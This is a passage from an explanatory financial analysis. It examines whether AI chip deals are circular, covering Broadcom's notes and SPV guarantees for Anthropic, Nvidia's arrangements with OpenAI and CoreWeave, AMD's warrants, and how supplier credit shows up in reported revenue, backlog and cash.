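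The Lloyd's losses came from customers who had the right to end their leases early, which Anthropic may not have. Broadcom also helps Google develop its chips, so it knows far more about future chips than a London insurer knew about IBM's plans and can set the terms of its support accordingly. Unlike the Lloyd's underwriters, it earns money from selling the new chips that make the old ones less valuable. But this gives Broadcom an awkward incentive, since every improvement it sells to Google or Anthropic could increase what it owes the lenders on older chips.

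Old AI chips might keep their value better than old mainframes did. In a shortage like the one behind Anthropic's costly short-term rentals, customers will take any chips that work. Anthropic would also be a natural buyer when the lease ends, because the racks would already be installed and running its software. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. If those contracts serve the same sites, Anthropic will still have electricity there when the leases expire.

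But that electricity may also lower the old chips' resale price, even if they still work. If power is scarcer than chips, a company gets more from each megawatt by filling the building with newer, more efficient chips. The outcome depends on which is harder to get around 2032, and nobody can predict that confidently today.

### How the leases relate to the $125.2 billion commitment

The $125.2 billion that Anthropic committed to its five-year lease with Broadcom probably includes the rent on the October equipment, though neither company has publicly confirmed this. Adding the equipment's $63 billion price to that total could therefore count the same chips twice.

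The note agreement took effect less than a week before Broadcom announced the roughly 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity in April. In October, Broadcom described the $63 billion transaction as part of the agreement for that capacity.

The amounts also roughly fit. The June deal paid $35 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt. At that price, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, or half of the April capacity. If $75.2 billion of rent supports $63 billion of equipment, as in the 7% calculation above, then $125.2 billion of rent would support about $105 billion of equipment, or 3 gigawatts. That is close to the April capacity of 3.5 gigawatts, given how crude the estimate is. These figures suggest that the lease covers most or all of the April capacity and that the October SPV finances a bit more than half of it.

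The June deal also shows how such a transfer could work. Broadcom had Apollo take over existing agreements to buy racks and the leases attached to them, so that Anthropic would pay rent to the new owner. Broadcom could do the same with part of the $125.2 billion lease. It is less clear whether the June leases are part of that commitment, because their equipment was due from mid-2026, before the new capacity arrives.

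Anthropic can use the notes to pay up to about 34% of its lease fees, but the SPV in the October deal needs cash to pay its lenders. On the earlier figures, 34% of the SPV's quarterly rent is about $1.3 billion. If Anthropic paid that share in notes, the SPV could fall behind on its debt.

On a literal reading of the terms Rijo describes, Anthropic would have to pay its rent to the SPV in cash and could use notes only for what it owes Broadcom directly. That would solve the SPV's problem, but this reading fits the numbers poorly. Subtracting $75.2 billion from the $125.2 billion leaves $50 billion, and $42 billion of notes would cover 84% of that, so Broadcom would wait years for most of that rent.

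Alternatively, Broadcom could accept the notes and pay the SPV the missing cash itself. On the same assumptions, these payments could total about $25 billion over five years. Broadcom would then be lending actual cash, which it would send to an SPV that had earlier paid Broadcom for the chips. A financing partner could instead supply the money by buying the notes from Broadcom.

Broadcom did not mention the notes in its October announcement or say who would make up the cash if Anthropic used them. Depending on who does, Broadcom's cash needs could change by billions of dollars a year, even if Anthropic never defaults and the chips hold their value.

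## What makes a deal circular, tested on other AI deals

In circular financing, money or credit that a supplier gives a customer comes back to the supplier as payment for its products. When Anthropic pays its rent with a note that Broadcom has agreed to accept, Broadcom is helping to fund the payment for its own products. The Reuters report on KSL called the relationship a prime example of the reciprocal spending that worries AI sceptics on Wall Street.

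Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker now has its $10 billion back, and has in effect swapped chips that cost $4 billion to make for shares in the AI company. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the AI company earns with the chips.

### Where circular financing starts and stops

Circular financing overlaps with vendor financing. A carmaker's loan to a car buyer is both, because the buyer spends the credit on the carmaker's car. If the carmaker only introduces the buyer to a bank, that is still vendor financing, but it isn't circular, because the carmaker provides no money or credit. A deal can also be circular without being vendor financing. For example, a chipmaker that buys shares in a customer provides money but no credit. A guarantee is a borderline case, but it can fairly be called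 circular when it backs a loan that the customer spends on the guarantor's products.

A carmaker's loan to a car buyer raises little concern because the buyer repays it from a salary that doesn't depend on the carmaker. Ordinary vendor financing similarly lets a customer buy now and repay the supplier later from its own income. Critics of the AI deals doubt that the customers will have that income.

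A supplier can also invest in a customer without requiring it to buy anything. Broadcom's $1 billion of Anthropic stock looks like one such investment. These investments can be hard to tell apart from circular deals because money is interchangeable, but a useful test is whether the customer could spend the whole sum with the supplier's rivals. If it could, the investment is not circular, even if the supplier hopes for orders.

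Round-tripping is much worse than any of these. Two firms swap payments that have no economic purpose, just to create revenue. In 2000 and 2001 the American company CMS Energy bought energy from trading partners and sold them the same amount at the same price. Neither side made a profit or a loss, but the trades added billions of dollars to CMS's reported revenue, and it later restated its accounts. In 2001 Homestore, a property website, passed the money through more companies. It overpaid other companies for products and services, they used the money to buy advertising from media companies, and the media companies then bought advertising from Homestore.

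A chip lease differs from these cases because the customer ends up with working chips. It could still involve some round-tripping if the price were inflated. If a supplier charged $130 for chips worth $100 and handed back $30 as an "investment", the extra $30 of revenue would be fake. Nothing public suggests that Broadcom has done this, though only the redacted chip prices could show for certain.

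### Four tests

Since a harmless car loan can be circular, the label alone says little about whether a deal is dangerous. These four questions are more useful:

1. **Does the supplier's money depend on purchases?** If the customer gets the money only by buying the supplier's products, the deal is circular. If it can spend the money anywhere, the deal is closer to an ordinary investment.
2. **Who bears the loss if the customer fails?** An outside lender that could lose its money has a reason to check whether the customer can pay. A supplier also has a reason to check, but it wants the sale.
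3. **Does the customer have outside revenue?** This means money from people who want the customer's product and have no interest in selling it chips. Money from investors doesn't count, however much of it there is.
4. **Are the goods delivered and used?** Chips that run models for paying customers have an economic purpose, whoever financed them.

Outside revenue deserves the most weight, because a loop with no outside income eventually runs out of money. Use is the hardest to check, because many of these contracts require customers to pay even for chips they don't need. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of a planned $518 billion of computing costs regardless of need.

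### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was circular almost by design. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that each gigawatt contains about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia would therefore have funded about 29% of OpenAI's purchases from it, less than the 34% of rent that Anthropic can pay in notes.

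The weak point was OpenAI's income. Its annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, while the Nvidia equipment for 10 gigawatts would have cost about $350 billion on Huang's figure. OpenAI could pay for that only by growing enormously or by raising money from other investors and lenders. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia's shares in it would have ranked behind all its debts.

By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Buying shares outright is less circular than paying for each gigawatt, because OpenAI doesn't have to install more chips to receive the next instalment. But OpenAI was also an early customer for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which were due to ship to it that autumn, so some of the $30 billion probably went back to Nvidia. Tech Times considers circular financing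 the deal's real legacy, which seems too strong for the stake itself but fits some of what Nvidia did next.

### The Ohio guarantee

In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt data-centre project in Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026; headline in Singapore dollars), the project would let OpenAI control its own infrastructure instead of renting from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and would secure long-term demand for Nvidia's chips. The talks also covered $350 billion of chip financing, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026). That sum matches Huang's estimate for 10 gigawatts. Critics called the structure circular.

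Nvidia signed a different deal on 17 August. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) sets out the terms. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the Ohio campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Nvidia guarantees the value of the completed data centres in the first phase, which totals 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for that phase and gets a stake in SB Energy. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) puts the stake at $1.5 billion.

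Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent, and then try to sell the site, before Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall. *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, says Nvidia agreed to "spend" up to $105 billion, which is misleading because Nvidia may never have to pay any of it.

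Most of the reduction from $250 billion appears to come from guaranteeing fewer gigawatts, since the guarantee was $25 billion per gigawatt in July and $24.7 billion in August. The two rates may not be comparable, however, because the August figures count only the power that reaches the computers. If the July project was the same 8-gigawatt campus measured with its cooling included, the guarantee per gigawatt fell by about a fifth. Nvidia can extend its commitment to the other 3.75 gigawatts, which would raise its maximum exposure to about $198 billion at the same rate.

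OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. That promise has some value if OpenAI only misses a payment in a bad year, but very little if OpenAI is insolvent, which is when Nvidia is most likely to need it.

Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site is not circular in the strict sense, because the money it supports pays for land, power and buildings, and none of it comes back to Nvidia. Nvidia gets the exclusive right to sell chips for the site, but somebody still has to finance those chips. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic are closer to circular, since the lenders' cash buys equipment from Broadcom. It is also too early to apply the use test to the Ohio deal, as OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts only by 2028.

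### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, gave OpenAI warrants as a reward for buying its chips. The warrants let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI plans to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. It can use the warrants in stages as it buys the chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600.

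At $600 a share, the full package would be worth $96 billion. The package is best understood as a volume discount that AMD pays in stock. The deal becomes circular only if OpenAI sells the shares, or borrows against them, and uses the cash to buy AMD's chips.

AMD is also less exposed than a lender would be. If OpenAI failed after buying 2 gigawatts, AMD would lose the other 4 gigawatts of orders but would not have to issue the shares tied to those orders. The deal dilutes AMD's existing shareholders, and most of that dilution occurs if the deal succeeds.

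Deliveries of the first gigawatt were due to begin in the second half of 2026, so most of the warrants still depend on future purchases. In February 2026 AMD also offered Meta warrants for up to another 160 million shares in a second 6-gigawatt deal. Meta had about $200 billion of revenue in 2025, nearly all from advertising, and could easily have bought chips without AMD's help. The same contract therefore looks like a discount for Meta but more like a subsidy for OpenAI.

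### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. In September 2025 Nvidia promised that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia was already a shareholder and bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026. In October, trend.at reported that Nvidia still takes stakes in cloud companies and rents their unused capacity.

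CoreWeave has real customers, including Microsoft and Meta, and its revenue was about $5 billion in 2025. As long as they rent all its capacity, Nvidia's promise costs Nvidia nothing and works like insurance, which helps CoreWeave borrow.

If demand weakened, Nvidia would pay CoreWeave to use chips that CoreWeave had bought from Nvidia. This comes closer to round-tripping than any other deal here. The payments would still have an economic purpose if Nvidia needed the computing power for its own research, as it well might. But if the chips sat idle, the payments would make CoreWeave's sales look healthier as outside demand fell.

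OpenAI is another large CoreWeave customer, with contracts worth about $22 billion. Some of Nvidia's money can therefore go to OpenAI in return for shares, then to CoreWeave as rent, and back to Nvidia for chips. Each payment looks like an ordinary sale or investment to anyone who reads only one company's accounts.

### Amazon's and Google's money for Anthropic

Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and fund the company on terms that depend on milestones. By Rijo's count, they and Microsoft hold $269 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts. Amazon's milestones depend on units of computing capacity, while Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, a difference that matters a lot for circularity.

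A capacity milestone is circular in much the same way as Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI. As Anthropic takes more of Amazon's capacity, Amazon releases more money, which Anthropic can use to pay Amazon. A revenue milestone works in almost the opposite way, because Anthropic has to sell more of its own product before Google pays. A company with no outside customers could meet a capacity target by spending its investors' money, but it would never meet a genuine revenue target.

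Google's condition is not entirely independent of Google, though. Google runs one of the cloud platforms that together bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. The businesses that use Claude there pay for it, so these are mostly real outside sales. But Google could in principle help Anthropic reach a target by promoting Claude or buying more of it for its own staff. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

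Both companies would lose money as investors if Anthropic failed, though Amazon's large gain on its early notes gives it some protection. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. Anthropic already uses both companies' chips to train and run Claude, so these deals do better on the use test than Broadcom's notes, which will pay for chips that start arriving in 2027.

### Nvidia's $500 billion financing platform

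Nvidia's August plan to raise more than $500 billion with six financial firms would shift much of the risk to outsiders because the money would come from third parties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (2026). *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026) lists the firms as Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the news. Some investors may have wondered why the world's largest chipmaker needed to find money for its customers, though one day's trading is weak evidence of that.

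If the outside investors bear the losses, this is vendor financing but isn't circular, because Nvidia arranges the money without providing it. The loans would also be useful evidence about the customers, because the lenders earn nothing from chip sales. Both advantages shrink if Nvidia has to add guarantees to attract investors, as Broadcom did. In October, trend.at still described the platform as a plan.

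### How the deals compare

The table applies the tests to Nvidia's first plan for OpenAI as the companies signed it, and to every other deal as it stood in late 2026.

| Deal | Does the money depend on purchases? | Who loses if the customer fails? | Customer's outside revenue | Are the goods in use? | Circular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, up to $42bn | Yes, they pay only chip rent | Broadcom or its financing partner | $17bn a quarter | From 2027 | Yes |
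| Nvidia's plan for OpenAI, up to $100bn | Yes, gigawatt by gigawatt | Nvidia, as a shareholder | Small next to the planned purchases | Plan replaced | Yes |
| Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, $30bn | Only loosely | Nvidia, as a shareholder | Over $20bn a year at the end of 2025 | New chips due from autumn 2026 | Partly |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, up to $105bn | Yes, the first phase uses only Nvidia chips | Nvidia, after attempts to relet and sell | As above | By 2028 | No, it supports buildings |
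| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Yes | AMD loses orders but has made no loan | As above | Due from late 2026 | Only if the shares fund purchases |
| Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, $6.3bn | In effect, since CoreWeave runs on Nvidia chips | CoreWeave's lenders and shareholders, including Nvidia | About $5bn in 2025, partly from OpenAI | Yes, while others rent them | Yes, once Nvidia has to pay |
| Amazon's funding of Anthropic | Yes, on capacity | Amazon | $17bn a quarter | Yes | Yes |
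| Google's funding of Anthropic | Partly, on revenue | Google | $17bn a quarter | Yes | Partly |
| Nvidia's platform, over $500bn | Probably | Outside investors, unless Nvidia adds guarantees | Varies | Too early | No, without guarantees |

Broadcom's notes are the most literally circular of these deals, because Anthropic can spend the credit only at Broadcom. But Anthropic is also one of the customers better able to pay. Spread over the five-year lease, $42 billion is $8.4 billion a year, or about 12% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI totaled about five years of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

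The dates partly support analyst Jay Goldberg's view that Broadcom is following Nvidia in using its financial strength to support sales. Nvidia signed its letter of intent with OpenAI and its promise to CoreWeave about six months before Broadcom agreed to take Anthropic's notes. But Broadcom's $29 billion backstop in June came two months before the Ohio guarantee, so the two companies seem to be competing rather than Broadcom simply copying Nvidia. If Goldberg is right, chipmakers now compete on supplier credit, much as carmakers compete with cheap loans. A generous offer is then weaker evidence that the customer can't borrow elsewhere, but competition can also push both lenders into terms they later regret.

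### Does circular mean that the demand isn't real?

Critics of these deals often go further and argue that the sales tell investors nothing about demand for AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The supplier funds the purchase.
2. A purchase that the supplier funds is not independent of the supplier.
3. A purchase that is not independent is not evidence of demand.
4. So the purchase is not evidence of demand.

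The opening premise is only partly true of most of these deals. Even if Anthropic uses every dollar of the Broadcom notes, it must still pay about $83 billion of the rent in cash. Some of Anthropic's cash also came from suppliers, but about 78% of the money it raised in November came from its public sale of shares.

The bigger problem is that "independent" can mean two things. It might mean only that the supplier didn't help pay. In that sense, the second step is trivially true, but the third is false. Most people who buy a house borrow money to do it, and that doesn't show that they don't want the house. Anthropic also has to repay the notes with 9% interest unless they become shares, so buying chips it had no use for would be expensive.

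Alternatively, an independent purchase might be one that the customer would have made without the supplier's support. Then the third step is more plausible, since a purchase that happens only because the seller pays for it is poor evidence that anyone wants the product. But the second step no longer follows, because a customer who received money from a supplier might have made the purchase without it. Meta, for example, would presumably have bought plenty of AI chips even if AMD had never offered it warrants.

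Showing that a customer's purchases depend on the supplier's funding requires evidence of what the customer would have done without it, because circularity alone is not enough. The tests on outside revenue and use are the best places to look for that evidence.

For Anthropic, that evidence currently favours real demand. In the third quarter Anthropic rented extra computing power at premium prices, which a company taking chips only because a supplier was paying wouldn't have done. This is weaker evidence of demand for the chips arriving from 2027, which Anthropic ordered on a forecast. The CoreWeave deal supports the critics without further evidence, because Nvidia pays only for capacity that no other customer wants at the price on offer. The original OpenAI plan falls in between, since OpenAI had plenty of users but could not have paid for 10 gigawatts from its own revenue.

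Critics have a better argument about forecasts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that AI companies' revenue forecasts may reflect circular financing, which can create "self-reinforcing capital loops". A supplier invests in an AI company, which then orders more chips. Investors see the orders, raise their forecasts and pay more for both companies' shares, so both can raise more money for another round of investment and orders. The forecasts could be far too high even if every chip were in use.

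Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters the result was "quite a concentrated bet" on whether two companies, presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, can earn enough to support all the financing. His claim is about future revenue, so it could be true even if every sale so far reflects real demand.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was warning that these arrangements tie parts of the financial system together, so trouble in one is more likely to spread to others. It was not arguing that AI demand is fake, though the phrase is easy to quote in support of that claim. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth.

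Each of Nvidia's contracts might look manageable on its own, but a cash shortage at OpenAI would hit all of them. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to OpenAI, and its $30 billion stake in the company would lose value. CoreWeave might lose a large tenant and call on Nvidia to rent the empty capacity. If OpenAI also defaulted in Ohio, Nvidia could owe money on the guarantee.

Such chains are hard to see in advance because the financing is opaque. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, the Bank of England pointed to special purpose vehicles that rely on leases, purchase agreements, backstops and guarantees from the largest technology companies. The Bank put those companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Broadcom and Nvidia were not among the five companies the Bank counted in this group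 in July, so the total probably excludes their guarantees.

The Bank was worried but was not predicting a crash. For its July report, its staff modelled a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters, set off by disappointment about AI's profits. UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points in that scenario, a drop within the range that British banks had already withstood in stress tests. The Bank judged that the small stock of AI debt at the start of 2026 had helped to contain the risk, but that the stock was growing quickly.

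## What supplier credit does to reported demand

When a chip company reports strong demand, it may mean its orders, its revenue, the cash it has collected or how heavily customers use its chips. Supplier credit affects each of these differently. Broadcom supports Anthropic through both the notes and the SPV guarantees, which also appear very differently in Broadcom's accounts.

### Four meanings of demand

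| Measure | What it includes | Where supplier credit enters |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Orders not yet delivered or counted as revenue | The customer can sign for more than it could otherwise afford |
| Recognised revenue | Products delivered, at their sale price | A credit sale counts in full if the supplier expects to collect |
| Cash received | Money that has reached the supplier | A note brings in no cash until someone repays or buys it, but a sale to an SPV brings in cash straight away |
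| Use by paying customers | Work the chips do for people who pay for Claude | Only indirectly, by making more capacity available |

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the quarter to 3 May, reports a backlog of about $164.6 billion. Broadcom expected to turn roughly 30% of that, or $49 billion, into revenue within a year. The total leaves out contracts that customers can cancel at will and contracts of a year or less, so it is a fairly strict count. But it does not separate orders from customers with supplier loans from orders from customers with cash.

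Adding up several companies' backlogs is riskier, because the same rack can be counted twice. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google's cloud business had a backlog of $462.3 billion, including sales of TPU hardware. Cape Fear interprets the June deal to mean that the SPV pays Google for the hardware. If Google buys the chips from Broadcom, the whole rack is in Google's backlog and its parts are also in Broadcom's.

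Investors who worry about vendor financing usually check whether revenue is growing faster than cash. That check would detect the effect of the notes. If Anthropic spread them evenly over the lease, Broadcom would receive about $2.1 billion less in cash rent each quarter. Broadcom (2026) reported $14.2 billion of cash from operations for the quarter to 2 August, so the gap would be noticeable but not dramatic.

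The check doesn't work for the SPV deals because the SPV pays for the equipment with its lenders' money. Broadcom records the revenue and receives the cash together, so the sale looks like any other. Investors can find Broadcom's support only in the notes to the accounts, which disclose its guarantee.

Broadcom's cash figures were healthy before either arrangement could have affected them. In the six months to 3 May, its operations brought in $18.8 billion in cash, more than its net income of $16.7 billion. It got some of that cash early by selling $2.35 billion of customers' unpaid bills to financial institutions, down from $3.95 billion a year earlier. The August quarter is harder to interpret because the June SPV may have paid for some racks by then.

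Use by paying customers is the most important measure in the long run, but Broadcom's accounts don't include it. Anthropic's revenue is the closest substitute. A fall in use might take years to affect Broadcom, because Anthropic must pay for most of its planned computing whether it needs it or not. According to trend.at, Anthropic considered such contracts necessary because it expected computing power to stay scarce.

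### When a sale on credit counts as revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company can count revenue from a contract only if it will probably collect substantially all of the money it is due. Accountants often take "probable" to mean a chance of around 75% or 80%. Because the test is pass or fail, a customer with a 99% chance of paying and one with an 85% chance produce the same revenue on the day of delivery, though the seller should set aside more for bad debts from the riskier one.

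If a customer fails the test, the seller can't record revenue when it ships the goods. It generally has to wait until it has received cash that it won't have to refund, and sometimes until it has no more goods to deliver. Anthropic has roughly $248 billion after its IPO, so it passes easily today. Broadcom would have to reassess if Anthropic's finances got much worse, so a crisis at Anthropic could stop Broadcom from recording new revenue from it even before Anthropic missed a payment.

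When a customer pays much later, the rules also require the seller to separate the price of the goods from the price of the credit. This prevents a company from inflating its reported sales by offering a cheap loan and charging more for the goods.

Suppose a customer buys chips with a list price of $100. It pays $67 in cash and $33 with a five-year note that compounds at 9% a year, with all interest due at the end. After five years, the customer will owe $50.77. If other lenders would charge this customer 12%, that future payment is worth $28.81 today. The seller should therefore report about $95.80 of revenue and record the remaining $4.20 as interest income over the five years.

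The result depends on the 12%, which is an estimate. At 9% there would be no adjustment. Broadcom's notes are even harder to value because they can convert into shares.

### Sale, lease or SPV

Separate rules apply when the supplier leases the equipment out. If the lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, or the rent is worth nearly as much as the equipment, the supplier treats the lease as a sale and counts most of the revenue at the start. Otherwise it counts the rent as it comes due. Many companies take "most" of the useful life to mean at least 75%. A five-year lease meets that threshold if the chip lasts six years (83%) but not if it lasts eight (63%).

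Suppose Broadcom supplies equipment worth $100 to a customer that pays $20 in rent at the end of each year for five years. At 7% interest, those payments are worth $82 today. The table leaves out interest income and the value of any guarantee.

| Arrangement | Revenue in year one | Operating cash in year one | Debt added to Broadcom's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lease | $20 | $20 | None |
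| Lease that counts as a sale | $82 | $20 | None |
| Sale to a separate SPV | $100 | $100 | None |
| Sale to an SPV that Broadcom must consolidate | $20 or $82 | $20 | $100 |

The customer has the same chips and pays the same rent in every row, yet Broadcom's first-year revenue ranges from $20 to $100.

A sale to an SPV counts as revenue when the SPV gains control of the equipment. Broadcom's promise to cover a shortfall in the equipment's value does not normally undo the sale, but Broadcom has to treat part of the price as payment for the guarantee. On a $100 sale with a guarantee worth $5, it would report $95 of revenue at first. An obligation to buy the chips back would be more serious, because Broadcom could have to account for the sale as a lease or a loan. The June agreement gave Broadcom the option to take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks if Anthropic defaults, which is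 less of a problem than a duty to repurchase them.

A company consolidates an SPV by including the SPV's assets and debts in its own accounts. The US standard-setter tightened the rules on when companies must do this in 2003, after Enron had used thinly funded entities to hide debt. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company must now consolidate such an entity if the company both controls the activities that most affect the entity's results and has a significant share of its losses or gains.

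Broadcom clearly has a share of the potential losses, so consolidation depends on who has control. For an SPV with one tenant and one set of chips, the important decisions are probably what to do with the racks if the tenant defaults or when the lease ends. Broadcom described the June deal as a transfer to an "investor partner" and reported a guarantee instead of a debt, which suggests it didn't expect to consolidate that SPV. It did not explain the accounting for the October SPV when it announced the deal.

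Consolidating both would add up to $98 billion of debt to the $66.7 billion that Broadcom already owed in May. Companies must also keep checking who has control, so if Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took over the leases, Broadcom might have to bring the remaining debt onto its own books during the crisis.

### What Broadcom has reported about Anthropic

Broadcom says little about Anthropic by name in its May accounts. In the note on the June deal, it calls Anthropic "a customer". Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Broadcom had named Anthropic in April when describing the computing capacity, but left the name out of both filings when describing the financing. The reason might be a confidentiality clause or just habit. CoreWeave similarly calls its largest customer "Customer A".

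Broadcom's backlog includes a long-term contract for custom AI chips that it signed in the quarter to 3 May. That could be its agreement with Google or with Anthropic, since both date from around that time. If Anthropic's whole $125.2 billion lease commitment were included, it would make up about three-quarters of the backlog. But companies normally report future rent separately, under the lease rules, so the backlog may include none of it.

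The note agreement also dates from that quarter, but Broadcom's table of future commitments doesn't include the $42 billion. This may not be an omission, because the table lists things Broadcom must pay for, and Broadcom will never pay Anthropic any of the $42 billion in cash. Still, investors learned the size of the facility months later, from Anthropic.

Broadcom's customer concentration figures also don't show how much of the hardware ended up with Anthropic. Its five largest end customers made up about 45% of its revenue, but many of its products reach customers through intermediaries, and direct sales to one distributor made up 42% of revenue.

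On 3 May, Broadcom had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55.2 billion falling in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. Because they commit Broadcom's own money, they are better evidence of what it believes about demand than anything its executives tell investors, though they are not evidence that the belief is correct.

### The revenue projections

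Broadcom projects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027, which began on 2 November 2026, and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to KSL's Reuters report. By comparison, the whole company, including its software business, was on course for about $106 billion in fiscal 2026. That total includes the $29.59 billion of third-quarter revenue reported in SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) and Broadcom's forecast of $34.8 billion for the final quarter.

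Anthropic should provide about $38 billion of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, or around a third, trend.at reported. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had earlier estimated $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

Broadcom would struggle to reach a figure near $38 billion through rent alone. Spread evenly, the $125.2 billion lease brings in about $25 billion a year, and the first year should bring in less because the chips will still be arriving. So Broadcom probably expects to record much of the hardware as sold on delivery, either to SPVs or under leases that count as sales. Its 2027 revenue would then include equipment that Anthropic will be paying for until about 2032.

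Outside financing is probably just as important for 2028. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the company's partnership with Apollo and Blackstone would enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of that year, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the June deal's price of roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $700 billion, twice Broadcom's projected AI revenue for both years combined. Much of that money would presumably go to other suppliers, and some of the capacity may arrive late. But Broadcom seems unlikely to reach $230 billion if lenders lose interest.

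Broadcom's management has described the projections as cautious. On the September earnings call, it told analysts that it had secured the supply it needed and might raise them if more supply, including advanced chip production and high-bandwidth memory, became available, according to the summary in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Management also said that rising memory costs were reducing profit margins on AI products. If Broadcom passes some of those costs on to customers, part of its revenue growth will come from higher memory prices instead of more computing power.

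### How much demand does the credit create?

Suppose a customer buys $100 of chips and pays for $33 with supplier credit, about the proportion in the Anthropic lease. The credit's effect on reported demand depends on what the customer would have bought without it.

| Purchases without the credit | Sales created by the credit | Extra sales per $1 lent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $0 |
| $70 | $30 | $0.91 |
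| $0 | $100 | $3.03 |

The supplier lends $33 in all three cases. In the top row, the customer had enough money and took the loan for convenience. In the middle row, it would have managed with fewer chips without the loan. The bottom row can happen if a smaller system would be useless or if other lenders refuse to take part unless the supplier does.

For the $125.2 billion lease, these cases give extra demand of $0, about $38 billion and $125.2 billion. An investor who subtracted the $42 billion of notes from Broadcom's orders would be roughly right in the middle case, but only by coincidence.

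Credit can also change when a customer buys. Without a loan, a customer might buy $70 of chips this year and $30 next year; with a loan, it might buy all $100 now. The loan adds no sales over the two years, but it raises this year's revenue by 43% and reduces next year's to zero. If investors project this year's growth into the future, they will badly overestimate demand, even though the customer wanted every chip.

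Supplier credit may also increase a customer's purchases without increasing the supplier's total sales. If Broadcom can sell everything it can make, as its comments about supply suggest, the loan to Anthropic mainly affects who gets the chips. For example, Anthropic might buy $30 more in chips because of the loan while Google buys $30 less, and Broadcom's total sales would be the same.

### Which case fits Anthropic?

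Anthropic needed more computing power when it signed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026) reports that demand was so strong that Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic (2026) described customer demand as extraordinary when it announced the deal, but any company would do that. Rationing is better evidence because it annoys customers and costs revenue. Anthropic was still short of capacity in the third quarter, when it paid high prices for short-term rentals.

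This doesn't prove that Anthropic will need everything it has ordered for 2027 and later. Its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers finding its models weaker relative to rivals such as OpenAI's. He expects growth to pick up again. But if customers moved to OpenAI permanently, Anthropic could have too many AI chips even during a global shortage.

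The terms of the notes suggest that credit from anyone else would have been expensive in March. Anthropic agreed to pay 9%, while Broadcom issued five-year bonds in January at about 4.4%. Convertible notes usually pay less interest than ordinary ones because the holder can also profit from the shares. An ordinary loan might therefore have cost Anthropic more than 9%, though this depends on the conversion price.

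Expensive credit alone seems unlikely to have cut Anthropic's purchases from $100 to $70. At 12% interest instead of 7%, the estimated rent on the October equipment would rise by 13%, from $3.76 billion a quarter to $4.23 billion. Anthropic was willing to pay well above contract prices for short-term computing, so it would probably have accepted that increase.

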